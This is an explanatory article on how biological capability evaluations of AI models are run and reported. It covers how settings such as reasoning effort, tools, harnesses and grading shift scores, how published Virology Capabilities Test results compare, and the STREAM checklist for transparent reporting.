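# Standardising biological capability evaluations of AI models

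## What a biological capability score measures and what can change it

Biological capability evaluations test what AI models know and can do in biology, especially what someone could misuse. Much of biology is dual-use; advice that helps a vaccine researcher rescue a failed experiment could help an attacker with the same experiment. Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model's capabilities may call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Governments also test models. The Forum's list of published evaluations includes a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 by the American and British AI safety institutes. Independent groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, do similar work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists Google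 DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the users of its virology test.

Biological capability scores are usually published as a percentage beside a model's name, and for some time evaluators had no common way of producing them. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, told NIST, the American standards agency, that developers and evaluators had not yet agreed on best practices for testing large language models. Public tests were even scarcer for specialised biological models, which work on genetic or protein data rather than text. The Center asked for a standardised set of evaluations for those models, partly so that each developer would not have to build its own.

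### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in the same month, divides evaluations into three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In a red-team exercise, experts act as attackers, questioning the model, following up on its answers and looking for ways its safeguards fail. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how people perform a task with and without AI. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random, and the group without AI might have only internet search.

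Benchmark results are easier to compare across models than results from red-teaming or uplift studies, because every model can take exactly the same test, often with no human involved. A red-team conversation depends on the model's replies, so no two models face quite the same one. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found it difficult to compare directly with GPT-5.4 because the two models had different guardrails. Each uplift study needs new participants, whose skill affects the result.

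Benchmarks are convenient, but they are an indirect measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. A model could do well on written questions about laboratory work without being much help to someone working in a lab. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) explains that SecureBio designs each test around one specific capability and then combines the tests into a suite. SecureBio still considers how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk an open question.

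The Frontier Model Forum also sorts evaluations by subject into four domains: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge about particular steps towards a biological weapon, and the ability to carry out such steps without a human. Some evaluations test the safeguards themselves by checking what harmful help the model still gives. A score of 70% in one domain has no particular relation to a score of 70% in another.

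### The parts of a result

Even within one benchmark, a score describes a particular system under a particular test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes the system configuration from the evaluation procedure. The configuration consists of the model version, prompts, reasoning effort, tools, harness and safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, number of attempts, resources, grading rules and comparison baseline. Changing almost any of these can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

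**Model version.** One product name can cover several checkpoints, which are saved states of a model from different points in its training. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within one week of April 2026. Some developers also offer names that always point to the newest release. An evaluator who uses such a name in March and again in June may be testing two different models.

The **prompt** is the question plus any accompanying instructions and material. Small additions can affect grading. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, includes a line in its troubleshooting questions that asks for a single error, because models tend to suggest several changes at once. In the same benchmark, models generally did slightly better when the data was in the prompt than when it was in an attached file, and very badly when they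 had to find it themselves. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores with attached files were artificially low because its interface did not accept the right file types. The style of instruction seems to matter less than one might expect. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers models released up to April 2025, reports no substantial gain from telling a model to reason step by step compared with giving it only the question.

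**Reasoning effort** is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) compares six models at low and high effort. On part of LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, GPT-5 rose from 66.6% at low effort to 74.4% at high effort, and OpenAI's older o3 rose from 70.5% to 74.2%. So o3 led by about four points at low effort, but the two were level at high effort. Comparing o3 at high effort with GPT-5 at low effort would make the newer model look almost eight points worse. More effort does not always help. GPT-5 lost about a point on SciEval, a general science benchmark. The setting still affects newer models' scores, at least outside biology. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of business data analysis, going from high to extra-high effort added between 1.9 and 11.5 points for GPT-6 and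 Claude models.

The same effort label can mean different settings on different models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains evaluation software called Inspect, which translates effort labels into whatever a given model accepts. For some models, "high" becomes a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens (fragments of words), and "xhigh" and "max" both become 32,000. Other models have their own named levels, and "high" on one of those may not correspond to 16,000 tokens.

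**Tools.** Web search and the ability to run code raised scores substantially on several groups of tasks in LABBench2, especially those that required finding a paper, patent or clinical trial. On tasks with genetic sequences, Laurent and colleagues describe tools as a "great equalizer" across models, so a test with tools may hide differences that a test without them would reveal. Tools can also lower scores. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that could answer questions unaided did worse on them when unnecessary tools were available.

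The **harness** is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it through a task. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% or 61.7% depending on which of three harnesses it ran in. An effect this large is probably not typical. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses on a coding benchmark and two others, then reran the same set-ups unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as the rerun did, but there were exceptions. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

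*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much the model and the harness each affect results. Across its medical tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes, the harness for 12%, the particular pairing of model and harness for another 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%. Because the harness's effect depends on the model, evaluators cannot correct a score by subtracting a standard "harness effect". The effect can also depend on the field. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), the model Seed2.1 Pro did better in one harness on biology and in the other on physics.

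Safeguards can lower a model's score, because the model may have learned to refuse some questions and filters around it may block others. If a model refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, it scores 45% when refusals count as wrong answers. Its refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions or runs it did not refuse, is 75%. Evaluators can avoid the problem if the developer gives them a railfree (or helpful-only) model, which has no system-level filters or learned refusals.

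**Question version.** Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, although the two cover similar skills. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, including open answers instead of multiple choice (where guessing among four options earns 25%) and data that the model has to look up. Their questions about figures in scientific papers show the effect of format more directly. Accuracy is highest when the model is given the figure, lower when it is given the whole paper, and lowest when it has to find the paper itself.

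An old question set may be contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination can raise a model's score through memorisation alone. One defence is for the evaluator to keep a holdout set of private questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

**Epochs.** Models often answer the same question differently each time. An epoch is one complete run through a benchmark, and evaluators average several to reduce this random variation. SecureBio ran at least ten for its question-and-answer tests of GPT-5.5. Averaging epochs does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. If a model's true success rate on questions of some kind is 60%, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points.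 Running the same 100 questions fifty times measures performance on those questions very precisely, but it doesn't help predict how the model would do on a new set of 100.

**Grader.** Multiple-choice answers can be graded with a key, although an evaluator still has to decide whether a partly correct selection earns credit. A human, another AI model or a program must judge open answers. SecureBio grades one of its hardest tests with a rubric that lists what an answer must and must not contain. For design tasks with many correct solutions, Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that check whether a proposed design would work. They acknowledge that their scores depend on how reliable these checks are. A stricter rubric or a different grading model can change the score for the same answers.

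The **expert baseline** is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. Changing it can move a model from "below expert level" to "above expert level" without changing the model's percentage. The specialists in SecureBio's baselines often answered only some of the questions, and one answered just two on one test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) adds human scores to Google DeepMind's published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and notes that the specialists took a harder format of the virology test than the model did.

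### One model, three scores

In a hypothetical example, three teams each run the same model, M, on the same 100 questions for one epoch, and M refuses none of them.

| Team | Reasoning effort | Tools | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium | None | Strict | 52 |
| B | Maximum | None | Strict | 61 |
| C | Maximum | Web search and code | Lenient | 74 |

A and B differ only in reasoning effort, so any difference between their scores is due to effort or chance. If the extra reasoning turned 14 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones, the net gain is 9 points, with a standard error of roughly √(14 + 5), or 4.4 points. The gain is about twice its standard error, which is decent evidence that effort raised the score but leaves enough uncertainty to justify running more epochs.

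Teams B and C differ in both tools and grading, and the table can't show how much of the 13-point gap comes from each. Team C can find out without running the model again, by regrading its saved answers under the strict rule. If its score falls to 66, grading accounts for 8 points and the tools for the remaining 5, again give or take some chance variation.

Suppose that a second model, N, scores 58 at medium effort with no tools and strict grading. The right comparison is with A's 52, which suggests that N is ahead of M. Comparing N's score with C's 74 would make M look far better, but no test has compared the two models with tools.

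### Three aims that need different controls

How much of an evaluation to hold fixed depends on what the score is for. To rank models at one date, an evaluator needs to use the same questions, tools, harness, grader and refusal rule for every model, and to match effort settings as closely as the models allow. SecureBio runs the evaluations for its public dashboard with identical configurations. Identical conditions can still favour one model, because the same harness affects models differently. Testing every model in two harnesses would at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice of harness.

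A consistent procedure matters more when scores are used to track progress over years. If an evaluator rewrites the questions or replaces the grading model halfway through, the trend changes for reasons unrelated to the AI models' capabilities. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning an old model from time to time. If its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. The other hazard is saturation, when top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Cai said in December 2025 that many biology evaluations had pretty much reached that point. Evaluators cannot tell from a flat line on a saturated benchmark whether progress has stopped.

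Finding the most a model can do requires nearly the opposite of uniform treatment. The evaluator relies on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, settings and tools to bring out what the model can do, and the best adjustments may differ between models. This aim matters most for decisions about safeguards, because a test with too little elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. NTI therefore treats a low score as helping to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluator elicited the system adequately. Scores obtained this way are poor for ranking models, since one model may have had a month of tuning and another an afternoon. In the invented example, a developer deciding how to protect M should care about the 66 it reached with maximum effort and tools under strict grading, and should probably try to push that score higher. Only the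 52 can be used to compare M with N.

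## The Virology Capabilities Test: one set of questions, several published scores

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is SecureBio's best-known benchmark, and several developers publish scores on it. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Götting and colleagues introduced it in an April 2025 paper. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) list it among the three benchmarks developers most often report for biological risk. They think it is substantially more informative than the other two, partly because it targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers rarely write down.

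### Writing and reviewing the questions

Each question describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was made. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience; the average was just under six years. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions, drawing on their own lab work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

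VCT focuses on virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related ones. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. Researchers routinely use all the remaining methods for beneficial work, so a high score is not a direct measure of how dangerous a model is. SecureBio argues that a model able to troubleshoot these methods could also troubleshoot more worrying ones. That seems likely, but the test does not measure it.

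SecureBio published a description of VCT but controls access to the questions. It licenses its evaluations to several AI developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes, describes VCT as shared across major labs through the Frontier Model Forum. (A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes alongside a model.) Restricted access helps prevent contamination, but most readers can't rerun the test to check a published score, so they depend on whatever the developer discloses.

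### All-or-nothing scoring

The same VCT question can appear in three formats. In the single-select format, the model chooses one correct option. In the open-ended format, it writes an answer and a grader scores it against a rubric. SecureBio recommends the third format, multiple-response (or multi-select), in which the model must select all the correct statements from a list. According to Ho and Berg, models do worst in this format.

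Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out the scoring rule for multiple-response questions, which have between four and ten statements each. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selected, and N is the number of questions, then

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

The term in the sum is 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. A model therefore scores 0 on a question if it selects only three of four correct statements, or if it selects all four and an incorrect one.

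Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Partial credit for each correct judgement would give the same answers a score of 90%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the same model would score 66% on questions with four statements and 35% on questions with ten.

In practice a model's mistakes won't be independent, so converting one kind of score into the other requires the individual answers. A model with a partial-credit score of 90% could have an exact-match score anywhere from 50% to 90%. It would get 50% if its wrong judgements never fell on the same question twice, because half the questions would then contain a mistake, and 90% if they all fell on the same tenth of the questions.

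Exact matching also makes differences between test-takers look larger. If each question has five independent statements, a test-taker who judges about 74% of statements correctly would score 22%, and one who judges about 85% correctly would score 44%. The score doubles, although accuracy on individual statements rises by only 11 percentage points.

Even the way software reads a model's answer can affect the score. The standard prompt in Inspect, the UK AISI software, gives models an answer template that includes a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the symbol before scoring. An evaluator who missed the problem would have published scores that were too low for those models.

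### The expert baseline

For the human comparison, SecureBio asked expert virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them a subset of questions in those areas. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post announcing the test, says the experts could use the internet. SecureBio's summary doesn't mention a time limit. The experts averaged 22.1%.

This is a surprisingly low score for specialists answering questions in their own fields. Each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. The scoring rule probably also lowers the score, since an expert who disagrees with the key about one statement gets no credit for the question. OpenAI reports an average human score of 40% for the single-select format in its system card for o3 and o4-mini.

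OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark and beat 94% of the experts. The accuracy figure gives every question the same weight. For the percentile, SecureBio compared the model with each expert on that expert's own subset of questions, then counted how many experts it had beaten. Questions in a field with many recruited experts therefore affect the percentile more than questions in a field with few.

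A model's overall accuracy and the share of experts it beats can differ widely. In an invented example, a test has 80 questions on topic A and 20 on topic B. One expert answers the A questions, nine answer the B questions, and each expert scores 30% on the questions they answer. A model that gets 60% on A and 20% on B has an overall accuracy of 52% but beats only one of the ten experts. Another model gets 35% on each topic, and so 35% overall, but beats all ten.

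In the 2025 results, accuracy and percentile at least put the models in the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75% of the experts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81%. But percentiles stop being useful sooner than accuracy scores. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, the model beat every expert with an accuracy of 52.0%, so a later model could get far more questions right without improving on that percentile.

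A model can also beat the experts without saturating the benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described VCT as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The highest score then was o3's 43.8%, and it is hard to believe that more than half the questions are impossible to answer correctly. They seem right, although the practical ceiling may be somewhat below 100%. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, which could be wrong in some of those cases.

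### The scores that developers publish

The table below lists VCT results from developers' 2025 and 2026 reports. In some cases SecureBio ran the test and the developer published the result. "Multiple" means the multiple-response format, and a question mark means the developer doesn't state that detail with the score.

| Published by | Model | Score | Questions | Format | Tools | Effort | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
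| OpenAI, o3 card | o3, o4-mini | Above 40% | 350, with images | Single | ? | ? | ? |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | GPT-5 Thinking | Above 22.1% | 350, with images | Multiple | ? | ? | ? |
| OpenAI, SecureBio's runs | GPT-5 Thinking | 41.4% | Full set, with images | Multiple | ? | ? | 10 |
| OpenAI, SecureBio's runs | o3 | 42.0% | Full set, with images | Multiple | ? | ? | 10 |
| OpenAI, SecureBio's runs | GPT-5 Thinking | 46.0% | Text only | Multiple | ? | ? | 10 |
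| OpenAI, SecureBio's runs | o3 | 44.8% | Text only | Multiple | ? | ? | 10 |
| OpenAI, SecureBio's runs | Grok 4 | 45.8% | Text only | Multiple | ? | ? | 10 |
| SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* | Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | ? | ? | ? | High | ? |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | ? | ? | ? | High | ? |
| Reflection AI | Beam | 52% | Version 2, text only (107) | Multiple | None | Highest | 3 |
| Reflection AI | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | Version 2, text only (107) | Multiple | None | Highest | 3 |

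The first two rows, both from OpenAI's own runs, can't be compared directly because OpenAI changed the question format between them. It used single-select questions for o3 and o4-mini, then switched to multiple-response for GPT-5 on SecureBio's recommendation. The change lowered the human baseline from 40% to 22.1%, and would probably have lowered the score of a model with unchanged abilities too. OpenAI presents its models' scores in charts, so the table gives only the baselines they exceeded. OpenAI's question set has 350 questions, compared with 322 in the published one.

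The reported expert baseline varies slightly. OpenAI calls 22.1% the median expert score, while SecureBio calls it the average, and the table of SecureBio's results in the same system card lists 22.6%. Reflection AI gives 21.1% for the text-only questions. These differences are too small to matter when models score above 40%, unlike the gap between the single-select and multiple-response baselines.

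SecureBio's runs for the GPT-5 card form two valid series, one for the full set and one for the text-only questions. o3 is ahead of GPT-5 Thinking by 0.6 points on the full set and behind by 1.2 on the text-only questions. Given how much the scores varied over ten runs, both gaps are about one standard error, so the sensible conclusion is that the two models were level.

Comparing text-only scores with full-set scores would be misleading. Grok 4 has only a text-only score, 45.8%. It appears to lead o3's full-set score of 42.0% by almost four points, but its lead is one point when both models are scored on the text-only questions. o3 and GPT-5 Thinking both scored higher without the image questions. If the full set had the published mix of 221 image and 101 text-only questions, GPT-5 Thinking answered about 39% of the image questions correctly, compared with 46% of the text-only questions.

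The GPT-5 card also includes results for helpful-only models, which don't belong in the same series. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 Thinking scored 37.7% on the full set, nearly four points below the ordinary version. SecureBio saw few or no refusals from the ordinary version, so removing refusals could do little to raise the score, and the extra training that removes them may have reduced the model's accuracy.

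Reflection AI tested Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), alongside 12 other open-weight models. All 13 were tested with the same questions and scoring rule, no tools, and each model's highest reasoning effort, so their scores can be compared with one another. This is also the most fully documented set of scores in the table. The ranking is less certain than it looks, because each of the 107 questions is worth 0.9 points and Beam's 1.6-point lead over Kimi K3 amounts to fewer than two questions per run.

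Reflection AI used a new version of VCT that SecureBio released in July 2026. It has 279 questions, 172 with images and 107 without. Only 101 of the original's questions were text-only, so the new version can't be just a subset of the original. Comparing scores across the two versions requires some way to link them, such as testing several models on both.

Beam, a free, downloadable model, and GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's leading models, both scored 52% on VCT, but the matching scores don't show that Beam has caught up. GPT-5.5's score covers all 322 questions of the original version, including the images, while Beam's covers 107 text-only questions from the new one. In the GPT-5 card, leaving out the image questions raised scores by three to five points. GPT-5.5 might well score higher than 52% on Beam's questions, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

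SpaceXAI, previously xAI, reports the highest scores in the table. It lists Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 side by side, at the same effort setting and without production safeguards, so their scores are probably comparable. The improvement from 65.5% to 67.4% is about six questions if SpaceXAI used the 322-question set. Without the number of runs, it is hard to tell whether that difference is more than chance.

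Comparing Grok with other developers' models is harder. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% without OpenAI's Codex harness, about 13 points below Grok 4.6. Grok may be that much better at virology, or SpaceXAI may have used the single-select format, in which everyone scores higher. The model card describes the questions as multimodal but doesn't specify the answer format, the version or whether the model had tools. An expert baseline would have helped identify the format, because a baseline of 40% suggests single-select and 22% suggests multiple-response.

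In the same card, SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on "Biosecurity VCT", which it describes as an internal companion test. The test combines questions that a model should answer with questions that it should refuse, and SpaceXAI gives one accuracy figure for both. If a refusal counts as correct on the second group, the score reflects the model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Either way, the gap between 67.4% and 47.8% doesn't mean that Grok is weaker on a more dangerous subset of VCT's questions.

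Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also includes VCT results, in a chart that shows Claude going from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. The post explains that the experts answered questions in their own specialities, but it doesn't describe the models' test conditions in enough detail to compare the results with other developers'.

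### Lists that combine the scores

Websites that collect benchmark results often put scores like these in a single ranking. TakeOverBench, which tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists ten models on VCT. Claude Opus 4.5 is first with 48%, followed by o3 with 44%, Claude Opus 4.1 with 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 40%. The page describes the test as 322 multimodal questions and credits the whole list to the April 2025 paper. The paper can't be the source of the three Claude scores, because Anthropic released those models between August and November of that year. The o3 score matches SecureBio's original result, so the list apparently combines at least two sources.

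The Claude scores may still be accurate, and Anthropic may have used the same questions and format as SecureBio, but readers can't check this from the list. Opus 4.5 leads o3 by four points, slightly less than GPT-5 Thinking gained when SecureBio left out the image questions.

LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists only one model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 61.0%. The site also describes VCT as a text benchmark, although more than two thirds of the original questions include an image. Combining this score with others published for Grok would give a smooth rise from 45.8% to 61.0%, 65.5% and 67.4%. The first of those is SecureBio's text-only result for Grok 4, and the last two are SpaceXAI's own results under partly unknown conditions. The 15-point increase from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 could come from a better model, a different answer format or both. Running Grok 4 again under SpaceXAI's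 conditions would show which explanation is right.

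## STREAM: what developers disclose about their biological tests

Most question marks in the table of VCT scores stand for details that a developer could have supplied in a sentence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of such details for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and version 1 came out in August 2025.

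### Who wrote it and what it covers

The eight authors include staff from SecureBio, Stanford University, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and GovAI (a research organisation). One of them, Luca Righetti, had already written a checklist for analysing developers' reports of such tests. The three lead authors each extended it separately, then merged their drafts. They asked for comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, chosen for their experience with transparency standards, test design or research on misuse. Five people then tried a near-final version on two published model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

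STREAM covers what developers report about their tests, not how well they run them. McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that a safety team could meet by describing its existing work, without much extra effort, and they say they lacked the capacity to cover more in a first version. A developer can therefore satisfy every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as readers get enough information to spot the flaws, so they warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

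STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. STREAM treats a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full marks on any criterion that applies. All the information must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from piecing together a result from several documents, which may describe different versions of the test.

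### The six groups of criteria

Three criteria concern the purpose of the test. The developer should name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability in question, say which scores would be strong evidence for or against that capability, and give a typical question with an answer. In STREAM's hypothetical example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a fairly easy test would rule out expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it. If two models scored 55% and 65%, the test would rule out that capability in the first model but leave it undecided in the second. Without the developer's explanation, a reader could easily conclude that the first model is safe and the second dangerous.

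Nine criteria cover how the test was built and graded: the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring rule, the source of the answer key and any departure from the test designer's recommended method. OpenAI's results for o3 show why the format matters. On the single-select version of VCT, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio tested both models with multiple-response questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI did name the format it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so readers couldn't have known that a harder version would show a difference between the models.

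For open answers, developers should also describe the graders and how often they agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two graders each pass 80% of answers at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that the authors suggest, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders actually agree on 84% of answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or only 0.5. When an AI model does the grading, the developer should name it, because automated graders have been found to favour models from their own family. If two developers each grade with their own model, both may report inflated scores.

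Under the three criteria on elicitation, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools, token limits and sampling method. The sampling method can change the score a lot. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering any given question correctly on each independent attempt. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts the question as solved when any of them is correct, the expected score is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Anyone who compared that with another model's single-attempt score would attribute the effect of the extra attempts to the model's ability.

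Three more criteria cover the results: summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and scores under other test conditions. According to STREAM, the mean and the maximum are likely to be the most useful statistics in most cases, since even one dangerous answer can matter. In its invented example, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. A rival's average of 60% would be well above the first figure but well below the second, so readers need to know which one the developer has published.

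Five criteria concern the comparison group. If human experts took the test, the report should cover their number, qualifications, recruitment, scores, time limit, resources and incentives. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took the harder format of the virology test. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer some other reference point, such as a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to look acceptable beside the best existing one, the acceptable level rises with every release.

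The last five criteria link the results to the risk decision. A developer should state its conclusion, how much each piece of evidence contributed, what results would have changed its mind, and whether it had recorded this before testing. It should also forecast how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, say how long its staff had to consider the results, and describe any serious disagreements.

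These details help readers avoid comparing risk labels that refer to different things. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk finding, Anthropic already treats several models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focuses on whether the model can replace or speed up expert researchers. OpenAI's "High" level is about helping novices, so a model could fall below Anthropic's expert-level threshold and still count as High.

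### A bare score, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "Model P scored 61% on our virology benchmark, exceeding expert performance." A version that meets the standard might read as follows (all details are invented).

> This test measures whether P can give novices the written troubleshooting advice that a virologist would give. We think a lack of such advice is a major obstacle for inexperienced attackers. The test does not measure hands-on skill. Before testing, we told a government AI institute that a score below 30% would be strong evidence against this capability and that a higher score would lead us to add safeguards. We ran all 200 questions, which outside virologists wrote, and two others checked each answer key. An answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. We tested the release version of P with its content filters off, at maximum reasoning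 effort, without tools and with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. P refused about six questions per run. We counted these as wrong and did not try to bypass the refusals because there were so few. The appendix contains our prompt and a typical question and answer. P averaged 61% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 54–68%), and its best run reached 64%. With web search it averaged 66%. For comparison, we recruited twenty virologists with doctorates through two professional societies, and each answered 40 questions in their own field. They had internet access but no AI, took about 15 of the 30 minutes allowed per question and could earn a bonus for high scores. They averaged 33% (27–39%). We therefore treat P as able to help novices, mainly because of this test, and have added stricter filters. Our safety team had two weeks to consider the results. One member thought the questions too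 narrow, and an outside expert reviewed that objection before release. We expect better tools and prompts to add about five points within six months, which would not change our safeguards. Our next model may approach our expert-level threshold.

Readers can now check the claim about experts. Refusals lowered P's score by at most 3 points, because six questions are 3% of the test. The experts could use the internet and answered questions only in their own fields, while P had no tools and was given every question. Both differences favour the experts, so P's 28-point lead looks reliable.

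The full version is much longer, but a model report usually covers several tests that share many of these details. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template that lets developers state the shared details once.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were already among the most detailed. Two analysts scored most tests independently, but only one did the first pass on Gemini. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some criteria differently.

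At most 23 of the 28 criteria normally apply to a single test, because some depend on whether grading is human or automated and others on whether there is a human baseline. This is probably why the study's total is 23. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 and partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven.

Reporting on individual tests scored lower than that combined record. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, a test about faulty laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

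The developers also left out different things. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human baselines but no confidence intervals. Each could have followed the other's example. No developer provided a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete results that would have changed the conclusion, and these omissions are harder to explain. The missing sample matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan.

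The reports came out before STREAM, so their gaps are not evidence that developers ignored it. They also cover only a few months of a fast-moving field, and the authors' impression was that reporting had been getting more detailed.

### System cards in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives much of the information STREAM calls for. OpenAI says it is worried about novices making known biological threats, and that their lack of practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles. It sets an indicative threshold for each of four tests of that knowledge.

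| Test | Questions | Threshold | Basis for the threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | 78th-percentile expert, rounded up | 55.5% (Sol) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 84.1% (Terra), refusals counted as correct |
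| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.0% (Sol) |

Sol and Terra are two of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI classed all three as High because scores on three of the four tests exceeded their thresholds, and added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI stated a threshold for every test, which largely meets the condition that Reed and colleagues wanted but found missing. OpenAI doesn't say in its biological section whether it registered the thresholds before testing.

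The table also shows how much "expert level" varies within one report. Using the most common answers from a group of experts usually gives a better result than asking one good expert, so the 80% threshold is probably the toughest of its kind. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. OpenAI gives the qualifications of its ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench experts but not their time limits or the resources they could use.

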